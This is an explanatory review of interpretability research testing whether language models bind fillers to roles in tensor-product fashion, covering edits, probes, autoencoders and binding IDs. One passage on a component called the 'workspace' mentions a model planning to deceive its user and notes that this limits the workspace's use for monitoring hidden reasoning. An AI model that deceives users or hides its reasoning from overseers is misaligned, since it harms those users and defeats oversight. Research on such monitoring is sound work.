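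McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. On average, the model's answer changed as intended 90.3% of the time. Some edits changed a filler. Given −2 + 3 × −4, for instance, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Others changed a role:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a formula | 97.8% |
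| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

The figures for moved phrases come from the task of changing past tense to present. Moving a relative clause can require a verb inside it to change from singular to plural, and the model made this change too.

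These edits altered the vectors at every later token that should contain the binding. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the affected tokens, changing the filler still worked almost as well, but changing the role worked much less often. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at the word itself but spreads information about its role over other tokens.

Since roles based on word order had also fitted well, the edits might merely have moved words to new places in a sequence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as these:

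- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from the fifth position to the eighth. But in one sentence it moves to the object of the verb, and in the other it moves from the object of the verb into a prepositional phrase. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for either sentence should also work on the other.

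With prepositional phrases, edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentence they were meant for and at most 7% of the time on the other. With relative clauses, they worked at least 98% of the time on the intended sentence and between 0% and 61% of the time on the other. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure, but word order also seems to matter in some sentences.

### Does the network really combine fillers with roles?

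A good fit doesn't prove that a network has a general way of combining fillers with roles, because it might have learned an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject". The formula can fit those vectors too if it has enough dimensions. For example, when every filler vector and role vector has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, each pair has its own column of W, which can take any values.

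McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs from the fitting. For example, they fitted the formula without any list that had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If the network represents each pair with an unrelated vector, the other pairs provide no information about the withheld one.

Even then, a decoder might do well by elimination. Suppose a list contains three withheld pairs. The best strategy is to put the other letters in their places and guess the order of the remaining three. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so the guess would be right one time in six. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. Tests with one withheld pair are uninformative because the baseline is 100%, but it falls to 4% for four pairs and below 1% for five.

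With larger numbers of withheld pairs, accuracy was well above the baseline in all twelve letter settings except the ordinary transformer on interleaving. It was also well above the baseline for full stops in all seven language models, except in some of their first layers. The same was true for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

The results for language models depend on a penalty that makes the fit use as few dimensions as possible. McCoy and colleagues chose its strength using one set of withheld pairs and ran the final tests on another. In three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. For GPT-OSS, these are the scores on the pairs used to choose the penalty, with two withheld pairs per example and a baseline of 50%:

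| Task | Without penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Python programs | 93% | 100% |
| Passive sentences | 100% | 100% |
| Present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% |

The penalty matters because many different formulas fit the familiar pairs equally well, and most of them give the wrong vectors for new pairs. Preferring formulas with few dimensions helps to find one that generalises, if one exists. A control experiment suggests that the method can't find a regularity that isn't there. McCoy and colleagues built one encoder that computes a tensor-product representation and another that adds up a separate random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both encoders on familiar pairs, but it predicted the vectors for withheld pairs only for the tensor-product encoder.

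The fit may have failed on arithmetic for lack of data. There are only ten digits, and the data used for the fit left out three of them in each position, compared with 20 of 300 nouns for noun lists. But GPT-OSS may also represent small numbers differently in different positions, and the experiment can't rule this out.

### How far the evidence reaches

In the 2026 experiments, people supplied the roles. McCoy and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted to study how a network represents structure, which is easiest when the structure is clear. The SCAN experiment shows that a program can find the roles instead. McCoy and colleagues also point to several cases in which a scheme with fewer roles won. But in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the winning scheme had more roles than its closest competitor, so the extra numbers that came with those roles may have helped somewhat.

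A more detailed role scheme can also fit a network that uses a simpler one. If a network uses left-to-right roles, for example, bidirectional roles will fit just as well, because the fitting procedure can assign the same vector to "second of three" and "second of four". A good fit therefore doesn't identify the network's roles exactly. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that some tensor-product representation matches the network's vectors.

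The method also cannot distinguish a tensor product from vector symbolic architectures, which are compressed versions of it, because W can supply whatever linear map they use for compression. McCoy and colleagues say they are committed only to what these schemes share, which is binding by multiplication and combining by addition. The evidence therefore supports role-filler binding in general rather than Smolensky's version of it.

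A more serious limitation is that all the inputs came from templates or small grammars, and a short conventional program could solve every task. Ordinary language has idioms, vague meanings and statistical tendencies that no list of roles captures. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that extending DISCOVER to ordinary text would probably require a method that finds its own roles and fillers.

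DISCOVER also doesn't show how a network produces its vectors. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that transformers compute tensor products. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how it grows.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found similar structure in a transformer that plays the board game Othello. Earlier research had shown that this network, which learned only to predict legal moves, keeps track of the whole board. Lee and colleagues treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible states of a square as fillers. They could read each square's state from the network's vectors with 99% accuracy. When they swapped bindings to change the board, the network's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules of the game require.

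This experiment doesn't show that binding is necessary, though. An older method that uses a separate vector for each of the 192 square-state pairs was just as accurate, and edits based on it worked about as well. The role-filler version needed 57.5% as many numbers, which suggests that the pairs share some structure. It still used 52 dimensions to represent 64 squares, a modest reduction.

Small networks sometimes learn quite different solutions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat lists of up to nine symbols. In networks with 512 or 1,024 units, each position had its own set of dimensions, and swapping the contents of these dimensions changed the right symbols at least 91% of the time. The same method never worked in networks with 48 or 64 units,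 which stored all the symbols in the same dimensions, with later symbols at smaller scales. Edits that took this scaling into account worked 83% to 87% of the time.

A sum of scaled symbol vectors is arguably still a tensor-product representation, with a single number as each role. But one-dimensional roles can't be linearly independent, so no linear operation can recover the symbols separately. The network has to recover the largest one, remove it and go on to the next. Learned representations can thus have the form of Smolensky's sum without the linearly independent roles that his unbinding requires.

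*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that if language models use role-filler binding, this may also explain why other ways of analysing them work.

### Why the fitted vectors sometimes work better

For longer sentences, the decoders did better with fitted vectors than with the model's own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, they reconstructed 96% of sentences from the fitted vectors and 71% from the model's full-stop vectors. This is surprising because the decoders had trained only on the model's vectors.

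McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the model's vectors have a role-filler structure, but only approximately. The decoder learns to rely on this structure and makes mistakes when a vector departs from it. DISCOVER averages over many sentences to find the regular pattern, then produces vectors that follow it exactly, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes on them.

They regard this as evidence for limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems without fully becoming them. A decoder can depend on the structure, which counts against the view that symbols have no place in explaining the network. But the structure is inexact, and about a tenth of the edits to GPT-OSS failed, which they take as evidence that the model doesn't simply implement a symbol system. They suggest that this inexactness may help a network deal with the irregular parts of language.

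The gap between 71% and 96% has simpler explanations. DISCOVER computes its vectors from the sentence itself, so it can restore a word that the model's vector has lost. The full stop also has to carry information for predicting the next word, which would interfere with the decoder even if the bindings were exact. Some of the edits may have failed because the role scheme was slightly wrong or the fit was imprecise. All of this is compatible with limitivism, but also with a symbol system whose vectors also carry other information.

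Nobody built roles or fillers into GPT-OSS, so it must have learned this symbolic structure from its training data. This partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's request for a mechanism that makes networks systematic. However, the training text came from people, whose own thinking may be symbolic, and language models need far more language than a child hears.

### Compositional representations without compositional generalisation

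Ordinary networks do badly on tests such as SCAN and COGS, which is puzzling if they represent structure so systematically. A network that combines "hedgehog" with the subject role in the same way as every other noun should also be able to handle "hedgehog" as an object, but Kim and Linzen's networks often failed to do this.

The experiments with withheld pairs are consistent with these failures, because McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only when fitting the formula. The letter networks had trained on lists with C in third place, and the language models' training data presumably included the test nouns in every role. The experiments therefore show that the vectors for familiar pairs follow a common pattern, but not that a network would extend the pattern to a pair absent from its training data.

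McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector for each word and is famous for regularities such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Word2vec stores these vectors in a table, and nothing in its design connects the entry for "queen" to the other three. The regularity appears because training adjusts each entry to fit the way people use the word. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its vector would stay arbitrary, even if the rest of the table were regular. A more complex network might similarly learn compositional vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

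This would explain why a transformer did better on COGS when Moisio and colleagues made the training data more varied. It would also explain why large language models do better than small networks, since fewer combinations are new to them. But McCoy and colleagues offer the comparison only as a possibility. Unlike a table, a transformer computes its vectors with weights shared by all words, so what it learns about one noun should partly carry over to others.

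Soulos and colleagues suggest that another cause may be overly complicated roles. In their SCAN network, a word's role often depends on which other words are in the command. For example, the first word after "after" has one role if the command ends with "thrice" and includes a turn, and usually a different role if it doesn't. Such rules work for ordinary test commands, but a new combination of words can easily produce the wrong role. Park and colleagues found a similar fault in Fast Weight Memory. On this account, a network needs simple roles that don't depend on the fillers, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee them.

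The fault could also be in the decoder, which might never have learned to use the vector for "hedgehog" as an object, even if the encoder produced the right one. DISCOVER could help distinguish these explanations. One could train a network on COGS, fit the formula to sentences with familiar combinations, and use it to construct the vector for "The baby liked the hedgehog". If the decoder gave the right answer from that vector, the fault would lie in the encoder. If it still failed, better representations alone wouldn't solve the problem.

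## How does this account compare with other explanations of what language models encode?

Most research on the vectors inside language models relies on a simpler idea than role-filler binding. The linear representation hypothesis is that each vector is a sum of vectors for separate concepts:

h = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + …

Here h is the model's vector at some position and layer, and e(c) is a fixed vector for the concept c, so each concept has its own direction. Lee and colleagues list directions that earlier research found for sentiment, toxicity and refusal, among others. McCoy and colleagues cite an example in which researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept mentioning the bridge when they strengthened that direction.

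### What binding adds to a sum of concepts

If the concepts are single words, the sum loses their order. Treating "cats as subject" as a concept fixes this. A tensor-product representation then satisfies the hypothesis, because each binding contributes one vector, W(f ⊗ r), where W is the matrix that DISCOVER fits.

Both accounts therefore treat h as a sum, but the linear representation hypothesis allows "cats as subject" and "cats as object" to have unrelated vectors, whereas a tensor-product representation builds both from the same filler vector for "cats".

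A close fit alone is evidence that the representation is a sum, but not that it binds fillers to roles, because the formula can also fit unrelated vectors if its filler and role vectors have enough dimensions. Testing for binding requires using fewer dimensions or withholding some filler-role pairs from the fitting.

### Deriving other methods from the formula

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang Enyan and McCoy derive four common methods of analysing networks from the tensor-product formula. They tested the derivations on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They also tested some of the derivations on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six symbols.

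The first method is linear probing. A linear probe multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for each possible answer, such as each noun that could be the subject. If h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, one can build this matrix without training a probe:

1. Subtract b from h and multiply by an approximate inverse of W, which recovers the sum of bindings.
2. Multiply the sum by the unbinding vector for "subject", which gives the subject's filler vector.
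3. Take the inner product of that vector with every noun's filler vector, which gives the scores.

Each step is linear, so all three combine into one matrix and a constant. A linear probe is therefore a form of unbinding. On EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors for search, the constructed probe identified every subject, and a trained probe identified 99.8%. On ModernBERT, the constructed probe identified 90% and the trained probe 99%.

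In this account, additive analogies follow from subtracting one vector from another. The vectors for the lists "3 5 0" and "3 1 0" differ by W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂), because the other bindings and the constant cancel. Adding this difference to the vector for "2 1 7" should give the vector for "2 5 7". In the recurrent networks, the vector closest to the result was the right one 99.2% of the time. Zhang and McCoy also computed the difference from the fitted formula, which worked at least as well and didn't require running the network on the first two lists.

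A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers use it to find concepts they haven't specified in advance. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each of the 159 bindings in their sentences (77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs). They measured how often a feature was more active on a sentence with its binding than on one without it. The constructed features averaged between 95% and almost 100%, depending on the model. Ordinary sparse autoencoders averaged between 73% and 98%, but they had to find their features without labels. Autoencoders trained with the labels did about as well as the constructed features.

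The last method, activation patching, copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. For example, a model that reads "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" should continue with "actor". Researchers can copy in a vector from a run in which the first noun was "linguist" and measure how far the answer moves towards "linguist". According to the formula, adding W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject) should have the same effect without a second run. Zhang and McCoy compared the two versions at every layer and token of three language models, and the effects correlated at 0.9998 or higher.

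These results are impressive, but they mostly support the claim that the binding vectors are added together. The sentences contain 82 different words and three roles, while the fitted filler vectors had at least 128 entries and the role vectors had four. The formula could therefore have assigned any vector to each of the 159 bindings. A table of 159 unrelated vectors would produce the same cancellation in analogies and could supply the same differences for patching.

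Zhang and McCoy found better evidence for binding by withholding seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects when they fitted the formula. On sentences with these new noun-role pairs, the formula still explained 95% of the variation in the embedding models' vectors, compared with 97% on familiar pairs. So an embedding model's vector for a noun as subject can largely be predicted from the same noun as object. Zhang and McCoy don't report this test for language models, though McCoy and colleagues ran a similar one on full stops.

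### How closely the formula fits

The formula fits embedding models, whose purpose is to represent a sentence as one vector, much better than the full-stop vectors of language models. The table shows the share of variation that the formula explains, and the share that sparse autoencoders with the same 159 features reproduce:

| Model | Type | Formula | Autoencoder trained with labels | Constructed autoencoder |
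|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 71% | 99.8% | 99% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Language | 64% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Language | 74% | 99% | 98% |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for language models because nobody trained the models to represent a whole sentence at the full stop. But the test sentences differ only in three words. If the fitting worked well, the quarter to a third of the variation left unexplained must come from interactions between those words, which no sum of separate bindings can capture.

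The autoencoders can set the strength of each feature based on h, whereas the formula gives every binding in a sentence its full strength. The autoencoders' higher scores suggest that a language model's vectors vary mostly along the directions of the bindings, but that the strength of one binding depends on the other words. The scores could also be higher because such similar sentences vary in few enough directions for 159 features to cover nearly all of them.

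### Probes that look for bindings

The Othello experiment tests binding more strictly, because its role vectors were too short to give every square-state pair an arbitrary direction. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that converts the network's vector into a matrix B and computes a score, rᵀBf, for each square r and state f. With 64 entries per role vector, the probe could simply rearrange the separate directions of an ordinary probe, but with 52 it had to find something those directions share, and it was just as accurate.

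To check whether any compression would do as well, they used singular value decomposition to compress the ordinary probe to the same number of parameters as the tensor-product probe. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 85%. This comparison gives the tensor-product probe an advantage, because they had trained it for accuracy, while the decomposition only keeps the compressed weights close to the originals.

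The role vectors also reflected the layout of the board, which the probe had no information about. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the role vectors were adjacent to it on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their role vectors were, compared with 24% in a control that replaced the network's vectors with sums of random ones for the same board positions. The linear representation hypothesis doesn't predict which directions will resemble each other, so role vectors add this information. Lee and colleagues nevertheless don't claim that the network itself represents the board as a tensor product.

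In *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025), Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues used a vector symbolic architecture instead. They gave six language models unfinished analogies such as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They trained a separate network, with at least 55 million weights, to translate each model's internal vectors into a vector of 4,096 entries. For this example, the target output was Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso, where ⊙ is the Hadamard product and each word has a random vector of 1s and −1s. Multiplying the output by the vector for Mexico should then give the vector for peso, plus noise.

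On average, the probe recovered the right answer 83% of the time and both parts of the pair, such as Mexico and peso, 76% of the time. It usually found nothing for analogies about arithmetic. When the right word wasn't among the five most likely predictions of Llama 4 Scout, the largest model, the probe still recovered the full pair in 70% of cases. Bronzini and colleagues infer that the model often encodes an answer it doesn't give.

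However, the probe may have supplied the answer. The test used the same word pairs as the training data, in different sentences. A network of that size could learn to detect "Mexico" and a question about currencies, and produce Mexico ⊙ peso from memory. Its outputs also have the form of bindings because it was trained to produce that form. The experiment shows that a model's vectors can be translated into bindings, but not that the model stores them that way. As Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge, the probe can't translate bindings back into the model's vectors, so their main experiments can't test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

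### A bag of concepts inside a larger vector

Part of a model's vector may hold only a list of concepts even if the rest holds bindings. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a "workspace", a small component of language models' vectors that researchers can read as a list of words. The list would be the same whether a model planned to deceive its user or a user planned to deceive the model, which is a problem for people who hope to use it to monitor models' hidden reasoning.

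Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace also encodes who does what. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, in active, passive and other forms, so that word order didn't reveal the roles. In three models, linear probes on the full vector identified the agent with 98 to 99% accuracy. Probes on the workspace alone were 57 to 59% accurate, slightly worse than probes on a random component of the same size.

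The workspace therefore looks much like a bag of concepts, and most of the information about roles is elsewhere in the vector. But the workspace does matter for binding in at least one model. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the workspace's most active directions at the noun in Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%.

A probe trained on two of the noun pairs did worse than chance on the third, even with the full vector. At first sight this counts against a general role of "agent". But in a tensor-product representation, swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the sentence's vector by a multiple of

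W((f_doctor − f_nurse) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient))

The direction that separates the roles depends on the nouns, so a linear probe for one pair of nouns may not work for another. Results below chance are still odd, and Dawlah and colleagues attribute them to the design of the test.

### Binding with tags

Some researchers started from the tasks that models perform instead of from Smolensky's theory. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied short texts which state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They propose that the model adds one tag, called a binding ID, to its vectors at "Alice" and "France", and another to its vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand", and then answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's. The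 tags for a name and a country can be different vectors, as long as the model treats them as a match.

If tags are simply added, one can estimate the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts. Feng and Steinhardt used this difference to exchange the tags of the two countries in a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters:

| Tags exchanged | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
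|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Tags from other tasks, such as one about coloured shapes, also worked to varying degrees. But Feng and Steinhardt found another question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

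Adding tags works for the same reason as adding positional encodings. France and Thailand are in separate vectors, each with its own tag, so addition doesn't mix up the pairs. Smolensky multiplied roles with fillers because addition does mix them up when they are in the same vector.

Multiplication happens when the model retrieves the answer. If an attention head computes its keys from the tags and its values from the countries, then without the softmax its memory is a tensor-product representation with tags as roles and countries as fillers. In that case, binding IDs are compatible with Smolensky's account of how to combine roles and fillers, but the model never has to store the combined result in a single vector. Feng and Steinhardt also found that the model confuses pairs whose tags are too similar, just as similar roles cause crosstalk in a tensor-product representation.

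The tags that language models use to bind items together appear to encode order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a small set of dimensions that mainly encode whether a pair comes first, second and so on. Changing these dimensions changed which items the model bound together. In Smolensky's terms, the tags are positional roles.

The order in which people appear is not enough to identify an attribute if each person has several. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that give, for instance, the birthplace and current home of several people. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the vectors for the cities formed a grid. One direction encoded which person the city belonged to, and the other encoded which relation, both numbered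 by order of appearance.

They then moved the vector for a city such as Berlin around this grid. The model's score for Berlin was highest in the cell for the right person and relation and fell as the vector moved away from it. Shifting the relation number in the question moved the model's answer towards the city for the next relation. Disturbing the vectors along the grid sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

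A cell works like a role with two parts, a person and a relation, so this is also a special case of role-filler binding. But the cells lie roughly in a plane, and at most three points in a plane can have linearly independent vectors. Smolensky's exact unbinding needs linearly independent role vectors, so it couldn't separate the cells of a larger grid from these coordinates alone, whereas attention with a softmax can pick the closest match. The roles may also differ along directions outside the plane, since Dai and colleagues looked specifically for directions that predict the two numbers.

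### Several ways to find the answer

Retrieval by order becomes unreliable in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine language models lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question. They propose that a model can find the answer in three ways:

- **Positional:** it looks up the group's place in the list, such as the fourth.
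- **Lexical:** it looks for the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Tim".
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer to the answer itself, such as "tea".

The reflexive mechanism matters for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Each token can only use information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "Tim" can't include "loves tea", which comes later. The model has to find a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

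To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose pairs of lists for which each mechanism would lead to a different answer, then copied the vector at the question's last token from one run into the other. Position dominated for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of answers for the middle groups, where the model often chose a group near the right place. The other two mechanisms mostly compensated for this weakness. A formula that combines all three predicted the answer probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every answer as equally likely.

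These experiments tested retrieval by replacing the vector the model uses to search, not the vectors that store the list, so they don't contradict the tensor-product account. They do complicate it, because the model can find the same filler by its position in the list or by its neighbour. Smolensky described both positional and contextual roles but treated them as alternatives. An analysis that fits only one role scheme could miss the other kind of role, especially on long inputs.

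In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in short programs. These contained lines such as a = 5, b = a and c = b, along with irrelevant assignments. To find the value of c, the network has to follow the chain back to 5, which could take up to four steps. It first guessed numbers at random, then favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned a systematic method that follows the chain across its layers. This is direct evidence that ordinary training can lead a transformer to bind variables systematically. It neither supports nor contradicts the tensor-product account, since a network could follow such chains with many different codes for the variables.

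### Storing order as size

The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied pose a more direct challenge to the linear representation hypothesis. The smallest ones stored later symbols at smaller scales. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and store the second symbol at a tenth of its size:

| String | Vector |
|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) |
| ab | (1, 0.1) |
| ba | (0.1, 1) |
| bb | (0, 1.1) |

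From one row of the table to the next, the vectors move along a straight line while the second symbol alternates between "a" and "b". No linear probe can separate the two cases, because no single point on the line has every "a" on one side and every "b" on the other. A network can still read the string if it reads the larger symbol first.

Csordás and colleagues present this code as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has its own direction or linear subspace. The code doesn't contradict the tensor-product account in the same way, because its scales, here 1 and 0.1, can be treated as roles, each represented by a single number.

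Zhang and McCoy found a similar gap between what their own recurrent networks stored and what a probe could read. In a network that reversed lists, a trained linear probe identified the first symbol only 59% of the time. Yet when they replaced the network's vectors with fitted tensor-product ones, the network reversed 99.96% of lists correctly. The probe's accuracy rose steadily with position and reached 100% for the fifth and sixth symbols. The network outputs those symbols first, so it may have stored them at the largest scale, although Zhang and McCoy didn't test this.
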